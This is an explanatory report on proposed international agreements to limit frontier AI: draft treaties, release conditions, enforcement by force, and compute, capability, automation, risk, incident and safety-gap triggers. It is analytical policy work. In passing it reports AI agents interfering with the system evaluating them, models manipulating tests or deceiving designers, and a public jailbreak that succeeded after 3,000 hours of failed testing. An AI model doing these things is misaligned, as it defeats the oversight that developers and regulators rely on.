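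The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the cap in under three hours, so an annual visit by inspectors would be useless there. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the draft's appendix allows two years to find all the clusters of 16 to 100 chips. That still leaves open whether inspectors could find chips that a government wanted to hide.

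Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The Council could limit annual production so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and is very unlikely to accept as a fellow signatory. Taiwan is also outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft's commentary suggests copying this arrangement.

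The draft covers national defence, which the Council of Europe's convention exempts. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer foreign inspectors and more automatic monitoring. This might make the agreement easier for the great powers to accept, but it could look unfair to other countries.

The ban on some research is probably the draft's most unusual feature. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today. A developer could then match a banned model without reaching the monitoring threshold.

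Members would prohibit or closely monitor work on better general training methods, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. They would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. These two kinds of research could be hard to separate, because a training method found while building a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

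The draft puts the leading AI companies' technical staff at about 5,000, few enough for governments to track many of them. The United States and China could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. There is also a gentler precedent in the international centre that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

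### Non-members and breaches

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any state outside the agreement. Such a state could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use. Joining would therefore be the easiest way to own a large data centre legally, and the draft relies on this to attract reluctant governments. It suggests sanctions and visa bans for those that still refuse to join.

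If one member suspects another, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. When the Council finds a breach, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend action under Article XII.

Article XII lets a member act against any country or group that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the agreement. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member can sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them in a military strike. The member must limit harm to civilians, publicly declare its targets and what would make it stop, and end the operation once the threat is over. It cannot annex territory or use the article as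 a pretext for changing a government. Other members agree in advance not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms.

Article XII lets a member act alone on credible evidence, without the Council's prior approval. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, so Article XII would apply if a country secretly trained a translation model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek-V3 used. Any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Most treaties leave the possible use of force unstated. Scher and colleagues put it in writing because they think doing so deters cheating better, but the text alone can't settle whether such force would be acceptable.

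### Stages and admitted weaknesses

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all of this at once, and they sketch one possible path. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems, and warn each other before large training runs. The full treaty would take effect only after they had tested verification methods and negotiated the limits. Because the early steps involve sharing information and giving notice, they could be useful even if the later ones never followed.

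Each step on the path depends on political will, not on a defined trigger. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the full agreement is missing. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could change this quickly.

The draft acknowledges that the world would give up some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It also acknowledges that inspections might leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. Another weakness is that leaving chips in place keeps breakout time short, since a country could expel the inspectors and start training in an existing data centre. If countries instead dismantled their AI chips and chip factories, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

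Scher and colleagues thought their draft agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it in late 2025, but warned that new methods could weaken it. They focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Models have improved a lot since then, so this part of the draft is probably the most out of date. If an existing model can do useful AI research, inspectors must also check what people are using it for, which is much harder than checking whether a data centre is training a new model.

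### Lighter designs

A treaty could leave much of this detail for later, as an earlier draft did. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which states would ban AI systems, and a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. Between the two, each state would regulate its own developers, who would have to show that they were taking precautions such as security measures and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI, no matter how little computing it used.

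Miotti's cap is the same number as MIRI's, but he bans possessing and using systems above it as well as developing them, so his treaty would now make dozens of existing models illegal. MIRI's draft would let people keep using them. Miotti and MIRI also count operations differently. Miotti uses a 32-bit number format, while MIRI converts to a 16-bit format or takes the raw total, whichever is higher.

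Under the 2023 draft, which does not ban research, states would meet at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, and Miotti expects them to lower it as methods improve. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap meant to hold AI capabilities constant would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP within five years. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s could do that much training in three days. Annual revision might work for a few years, but after that governments would have to monitor very small clusters or slow research on training methods.

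Enforcement is also much lighter. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate over inspections and an international agency. They would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation, with no agreed penalties. Any two ratifications would bring the treaty into force, so it could begin quickly without binding any country that has an AI industry. Its author still considers the issue urgent, and his *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

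A middle option is to certify states. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an international organisation that would check whether each state enforces agreed minimum standards on its own developers, for instance through licensing. The organisation would certify states, which would remain responsible for regulating companies. Certified states could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states and stop selling those states specialised chips. Similar arrangements exist in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

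How strict the scheme would be depends on its standards. States could start with basic safety tests and later add a cap on training without building a new institution. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, and its main penalty is the loss of trade. That penalty could be severe for a small country but would be much harder to impose on the United States or China, because everyone else would have to stop buying their AI products.

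| Proposal | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters, some research | US and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body, national intelligence | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort |
| Miotti | Systems above 10^24 FLOP, and all human-level AI | Each state, until states agree on an agency | Report to the UN Security Council, negotiation |
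| Trager and colleagues | Civilian AI from states with inadequate rules | Each state checks its companies, and an international body certifies the state | Loss of certification and trade |

Some proposals would slow AI development without halting it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, slowly and in full view of each other. All AI research would become public, which is nearly the opposite of MIRI's proposed ban on publishing the most sensitive work. Openness would make a rival's progress easier to notice, but it would also give everyone the methods to speed up if the deal collapsed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a pause would depend on audit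 results.

### How would the limits end?

A release condition is something that must happen before governments relax or end the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest several: a research field with years of success at solving AI control problems, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong safeguards against misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. They leave the details open. Their treaty has no end date, and since the United States and China can each veto any relaxation, either could keep the limits in force indefinitely.

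Miotti would let the new international agency lift the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The same agency would research very powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work. A US bill would instead ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Past treaties offer little guidance on when an AI agreement should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight treaties and treaty regimes on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover withdrawal by individual countries. Several allow a country to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered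 its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea invoked one when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many governments still do not accept that it has left.

An AI agreement may need a new kind of provision because supporters of limits often expect the danger to be solvable. By contrast, few people think another twenty years of research would make nuclear weapons safe to spread.

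According to Finke, a good release condition has four properties. It should be accurate, meaning it is met when the danger has fallen and not before. The parties should be able to verify that it has been met. It should leave states enough sovereignty that they are willing to join and stay, and it should preferably have worked in an earlier treaty. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

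It is hard to find a condition for ending the limits that is both easy to verify and a good measure of safety. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it will arrive whether or not AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a more accurate measure, but people can keep disagreeing over whether there has been enough. A period without serious AI accidents falls between the two. It would provide little evidence about the more powerful systems that the treaty had prevented, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident on purpose.

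Companies would also work hard to meet any condition blocking a new model, whatever the condition's original purpose. Finke describes a test in which, over 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got an AI system to give harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Under a treaty that counted the first result as proof of safety, limits would have been relaxed by mistake.

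For these reasons Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out release conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. These conditions would then need the parties' approval. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states researched the problem before they settled on precise rules. Unlike the convention, it would impose limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

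Finke's plan sensibly avoids asking negotiators to define safety before anyone knows how. Its weakness is that one major power can end the limits by rejecting both the proposed conditions and an extension, whereas under MIRI's draft, one major power can keep the limits in place by refusing to agree. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, but that would help only if the country that wanted to race was outside the group or accepted being outvoted.

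A known end date also weakens the threat of retaliation that deters cheating in some agreements. In the earlier example with a 4% risk, mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each state, mutual racing 0, and cheating alone 6. A state that cheats in the fifth year therefore gains 3, and if the agreement is about to lapse, the other side has nothing to threaten it with. If the parties might extend the agreement by two years, the cheater risks losing 3 in each of those years, so complying is better only if the chance of an extension is above 50%. The end date would do less harm if both states put the risk above 7%, since neither would then want to race alone.

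The proposals also differ on how quickly a member may leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, Miotti six, and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues twelve. Finke bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the treaty started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. The MIRI draft treats withdrawal as the threat. A departing state must spend its twelve months giving up or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and Article XII continues to apply to it. This would strongly deter most countries from leaving, but it is difficult to imagine the United States or China handing over its data centres before withdrawing.

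### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) contains the best-known conditions for lifting a ban on AI development. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would keep until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would do the work safely and stay in control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. More than 70,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the supporters, so support is not confined to one political camp.

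The scientific condition could be accurate, but it would be hard to verify. Someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many can dissent from a broad consensus. Many of the leading experts work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, while some others have spent years campaigning for it. Finke considers a council of experts but notes that governments and experts may weigh the risks differently, so a state could find the council's verdict far too strict or too lax. Giving the council narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, would make disagreement less likely, but the list might be the wrong one.

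The condition of public support concerns whether the people who would bear the risk have accepted it. It has little to do with whether a system is safe, which most people can't judge, and people might reasonably refuse even a safe superintelligence if it took their jobs. A treaty would have to specify whose support it required. A referendum in each member state would give every electorate a veto, and opinion polls are less reliable in countries where people can't safely criticise the government. A statement meant to gather signatures can leave this open, but if a treaty did, each government could form its own view of when the ban had ended.

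### Limits that lapse too early or never

If limits end too early, the danger could return all at once. Finke notes that a cap on computing would not stop progress in training methods and data, and that companies expecting the cap to expire could spend the time preparing. Suppose methods improved threefold each year during a five-year cap. By the end, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve what would have taken about 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP at the start. Without a cap, developers would have passed through the capability levels in between and had some chance to notice problems there. Progress would probably be slower under a cap, because researchers find many improvements through large experiments, but the jump could still be big. A research ban like MIRI's would make the jump smaller.

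A limit that never ends has other drawbacks. People would lose any benefits a safe and more capable AI could have brought, perhaps including treatments for diseases that now kill millions. The authorities that monitor chips and researchers would become permanent, as would the joint control of the United States and China over everyone else's computing. Governments might also refuse to sign if they saw no way out. The parties can always legally end a treaty if all of them consent, but any party that benefits from the limits can refuse.

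Safety research could make a permanent limit harder to enforce. In the worked example, a deal between two states that see a 10% risk needs monitoring but no penalty. If research cut the risk to 2%, the deal would need a heavy penalty, while people would be starting to question whether they needed the deal. Below 1%, it would no longer benefit either state. Scher and colleagues foresee a related dilemma, in which leaders who fear that a secret project will succeed despite the treaty consider leaving the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

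A strict cap may also prevent the research that would justify lifting it. Scientists can learn a lot from existing models, but some failures may appear only in more capable ones. MIRI's draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, which helps if both superpowers trust the evaluators.

Raising the cap in steps would be a compromise. Finke expects a series of gradual increases, and OpenAI has recently proposed something similar for AI companies. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits would loosen as confidence in safety grew, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Small steps would make each mistake smaller and give researchers slightly stronger models to study. But governments couldn't fully undo a step that went too far, because even if they lowered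 the cap again, the model would already exist and someone might have copied it.

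## Which thresholds could trigger binding limits?

Governments could negotiate binding limits in advance and leave them dormant until a model or developer reached an agreed trigger. Such an agreement may be easier to sign than an immediate cap, because nobody has to give anything up yet. It also suits governments that disagree about the danger. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, notes that such conditional commitments are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away can sign and expect the limits never to apply.

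Proposals use six main kinds of trigger: training compute, dangerous capabilities, the automation of AI research, an estimated level of risk, serious incidents, and safety methods falling behind. Some would be much easier than others for an outsider to verify.

### Training compute

A compute trigger applies to any model whose training takes more than a set number of operations. A developer can work out the total beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, so a government could act before the model exists. Inspectors can also physically count the chips.

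Lawmakers already use thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and an executive order by President Biden, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews international proposals published since 2023 and finds that most set lower thresholds. Miotti's draft treaty would start regulating at 10^21 FLOP and Tolga Bilge's at 10^23, while Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10^25. Bilge's treaty would let only a joint international laboratory exceed 10^23, and would cap that laboratory at 2.5 × 10^25.

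Models released in 2026 pose a problem for all of these thresholds. According to Our World in Data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, using figures published by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier. A limit triggered at 10^26 FLOP would therefore have applied to GPT-6 Astra but not to several of its serious competitors.

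Outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute were generally too high, and outsiders often cannot estimate a model's compute at all. About half of the notable models in the database behind Our World in Data's chart have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

Better training methods also wear a compute threshold down. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI, a research group, describes how to make such an estimate: combine the trend in capability scores with data on training compute, then work out statistically how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software. At a sixfold yearly gain, what takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 after

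ln(100) / ln(6) ≈ 2.6 years.

With the threefold gain that Scher and colleagues assumed in MIRI's draft, it would take 4.2 years. The difference matters for their chip rules. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest the rules would let owners keep outside monitored facilities, needs about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the sixfold rate continued, someone could start training on such a cluster in mid-2029 and by 2031 have a model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train today.

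This arithmetic may be too pessimistic, because some improvements only help large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. To the extent that real gains are like this, small clusters will fall behind the sixfold trend.

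*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, called Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. It mentions Plan A, a proposal to make training methods public on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to use them. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

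The usual answer is to lower the threshold regularly. Heim and Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. At a sixfold yearly efficiency gain, each two-monthly revision would have to cut the threshold by about a quarter to hold capability constant. Anthropic has already moved in this direction, and since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on remarks by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He thinks this would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes its training is more efficient. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

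Negotiators would also have to agree on which computing to count. Some experts count only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Others add later training, or even the computing people use to run the finished model. Leaving out the later stages would give developers a reason to shift work into them.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, and their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses it only to select which models auditors must examine. The auditors' findings then determine whether development has to pause.

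Scholefield and colleagues set no FLOP figure. National AI safety institutes would choose the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it, and could add other measures. Their proposed treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it could work only if the United States and China both joined. Unlike Bilge and Miotti, they make no exception for an international laboratory.

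A developer above the threshold would face audits of its model, its security and its governance. An institute or another public body would test the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with some access to its inner workings and not just its answers. The security audit is needed because a thief who copied a model could strip out its safeguards. The governance audit would examine how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. Accredited private firms could do the security and governance audits, as in other dangerous industries. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers are and report how much computing they use.

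The institutes could order a pause if a developer failed to convince them that its model posed no unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or deliberate misuse. The member states would then have to make the developer stop. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to governments, so a state that ignored its own institute's finding would be in breach, but nobody else could halt the training run directly.

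This division of labour is sensible, but it gives the institutes a hard job. The British institute has acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. For security reasons, an institute may also be able to test thoroughly only the models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models. China does not belong to the existing network of institutes, and the treaty has no rule for disagreements between institutes.

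### Dangerous capabilities and red lines

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, however its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives an example that several companies use in their safety policies: the ability to help people with a basic technical background create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, researchers can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups measures how much the model helps.

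At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, leading researchers from China and the West endorsed five such thresholds, or "red lines". They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power unduly, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. It should also be unable to consistently deceive its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines. In Venice six months later, participants proposed that national authorities agree in advance on tripwires and contingency plans.

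The Beijing list is an achievement, but a treaty would need much more precise wording. For example, if a company's AI designs its successor and an engineer clicks a button to approve each step, it is hard to say whether the system has improved itself without human approval.

Three nonprofits launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The letter set no specific red lines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Global call for AI red lines*. This probably made it easier to sign, but it left governments to decide which red lines to set, the Question they were most likely to disagree on.

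As of early December 2026, governments still have no such agreement. The New Delhi Declaration is nonbinding, and the UN dialogue does not meet again until May 2027, so they will almost certainly miss the deadline.

The main weakness of capability triggers is that capabilities are hard to measure. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the result considerably, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, adds that passing a test of biological knowledge doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than making a pathogen. A model that fails, however, is probably safe in that respect. He recommends tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a large controlled trial with novices.

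Good tests are also becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks. With two people per task, this would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. A government could afford that, but it would have to pay again whenever models outgrew the tasks.

One reply is that a trigger requires less information from a test than a forecast does. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. That ranking would be enough for a rule covering any model more capable than a named existing one. Regulators would still have to choose the reference model without knowing how far it was from being dangerous.

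Another reply is to reverse the burden of proof. Miotti would require developers to show that a model is safe, as companies in many dangerous industries must, so an unclear result would count against the developer. Who bears the burden could matter more than the quality of the test, because if results are ambiguous, nearly all models would be blocked under Miotti's rule but allowed under a rule that requires proof of danger.

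### AI that automates AI research

Many researchers worry most about AI that can do AI research, because each generation could then help build the next one faster than people could check it. A trigger would be a specified level of automation in that research, or a specified speed-up in progress caused by automation. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this type, for "dramatic acceleration".

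METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated this at Anthropic in October 2026, with unusual access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the report, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold.

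METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an outside body can measure automation if a company cooperates, and why a rival government might still not believe the result. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence because it could help other developers move faster. China would want to see that evidence before accepting a claim about an American company, and the United States would want the same for a Chinese one.

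Public tests avoid the secrecy. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The paper's full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

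Several checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider earlier in the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ends of that interval are 13 months apart, so negotiators could have argued for a year over whether the model had reached a trigger of, say, 20 hours.

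The same proportional increase in time horizon can also be harder to achieve from one starting point than from another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

It is also unclear whether the tasks resemble real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's update included some tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed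 tests useful. Even on these tasks, the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

Even full automation might not lead to runaway progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must speed up research with a fixed supply of chips, and the research must produce better models. He thinks the doubling of speed at Anthropic rules out the strongest form of the view that a shortage of chips will hold back progress, but a shortage could still slow progress later. A trigger based on automation might therefore impose unnecessary limits.

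Supporters of an early trigger can reply that it is worth some false alarms, and that regulators could use outward signs. In September 2026 Anthropic published three measures of its own work: how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among kinds of work. It also promises, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector could check that a company had moved half its chips from research to serving customers without learning what the researchers had discovered.

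### An estimated level of risk

A risk trigger brings limits into force when the estimated chance of catastrophe exceeds an agreed number. This is the most direct trigger, since the others are all attempts to approximate risk. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

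The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards, models how they could lead to harm and shows that the risk stays below a set level. For now, the argument might rest on tests showing that a model lacks some ability. Later it might include mathematical proofs about how the system behaves.

Nuclear engineers can base their estimate on decades of recorded failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable data for a model that deceives its developer, so a figure of one in 10,000 would mostly reflect the judgement of whoever produced it. Governments would also choose experts whose numbers suited them. In the earlier example, where one state puts the risk at 10% and the other at 4%, the first would consider a 5% trigger met and the second would not, and neither could prove the other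 wrong.

A numerical risk limit still has some use, because setting one forces people to state how much danger they would accept. Negotiators could agree on a limit privately and then choose compute thresholds and tests strict enough to keep the risk below it. If they disagreed about whether a test was strict enough, they would at least know whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much risk to take.

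### Serious incidents

With an incident trigger, limits begin after something has gone wrong, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or causing many deaths. An incident is easier to understand and harder to dismiss than an expert's estimate. Scholefield and colleagues recommend compulsory incident reporting partly because they expect the public and politicians to react more to actual harm than to warnings.

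Wagman objects to waiting for proof of this kind. She argues that it may be too late to intervene once a model can copy itself and evade control. An incident trigger also encourages concealment. If reporting an accident would stop a country's most valuable industry, the company and the government would both have reasons to call it a software fault. A foreign state could even try to provoke an accident.

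Counting near misses would trigger limits earlier. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, might qualify. McCandlish says the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is a good argument for using an incident trigger alongside a compute threshold. But near misses are more open to interpretation than disasters, so the parties would need a severity scale, like the seven-level one for nuclear accidents, and investigators who could read the system's records before the company could edit them.

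### Safety methods that fall behind

The last kind of trigger compares how capable AI is with how well people can understand and control it. Limits begin when the gap between them grows too wide. This fits the usual argument for restraint better than a fixed capability threshold, because a very capable system might be acceptable if its developers could reliably control it.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit for companies based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower loss is better, and companies would agree not to go below a certain level until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" had reached a concrete milestone. He published OpenAI's own figures to start the process. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki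 concedes that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

Recent figures suggest that the gap could widen quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same data from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

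Loss doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One problem Anthropic raises is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

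A company could also manipulate the score to make its model look less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a very capable model would get an infinitely bad score if it never used the letter Z, because loss is infinite when a model gives zero probability to text that does occur. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Some honest changes to training also make scores hard to compare. A common test set would help with comparisons between companies, but it would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

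Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would save better training methods until the limit ended, so they would add limits on research into pretraining methods. Finke has the same worry about a cap on computing. Larsen and colleagues still think even the simple version would do more good than harm, because it would slow development somewhat and create a standard that people could improve.

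The safety half of the comparison is less developed, because Pachocki did not define the milestone or say who would decide when a company had reached it. A company could choose an easy milestone, such as monitoring 99% of its agents' actions, even though the unmonitored 1% might include the only ones that mattered.

Under Wagman's proposal, the United States and China would agree in advance on a list of warning signs, and specified development work would slow or pause when these showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Her examples are rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards biological or cyber weapons, unusual increases in computing, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

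She argues that agreeing on when to slow AI development is more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on its pace, because two governments that disagree about almost everything else would both lose from a catastrophe. The list is useful because a developer would find it hard to hide all the signs at once. But "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" all need numerical definitions. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so even a fourfold increase in a year would be normal. The parties would also have to decide whether one sign was enough to trigger a slowdown or several were needed.

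### What makes a trigger usable?

A usable trigger must be observable by rivals, hard to game and early enough to leave time for a response. The parties must also agree on who decides that someone has reached it. The table rates the six kinds of trigger on the first three requirements. These ratings are judgements, and better monitoring could change some of them.

| Trigger | Can rivals observe it? | Is it hard to game? | Is it early enough? |
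|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Mostly, if they can monitor chips | Moderately, but better methods erode it | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities | Only with access to the model | No, if the developer runs the tests | Sometimes |
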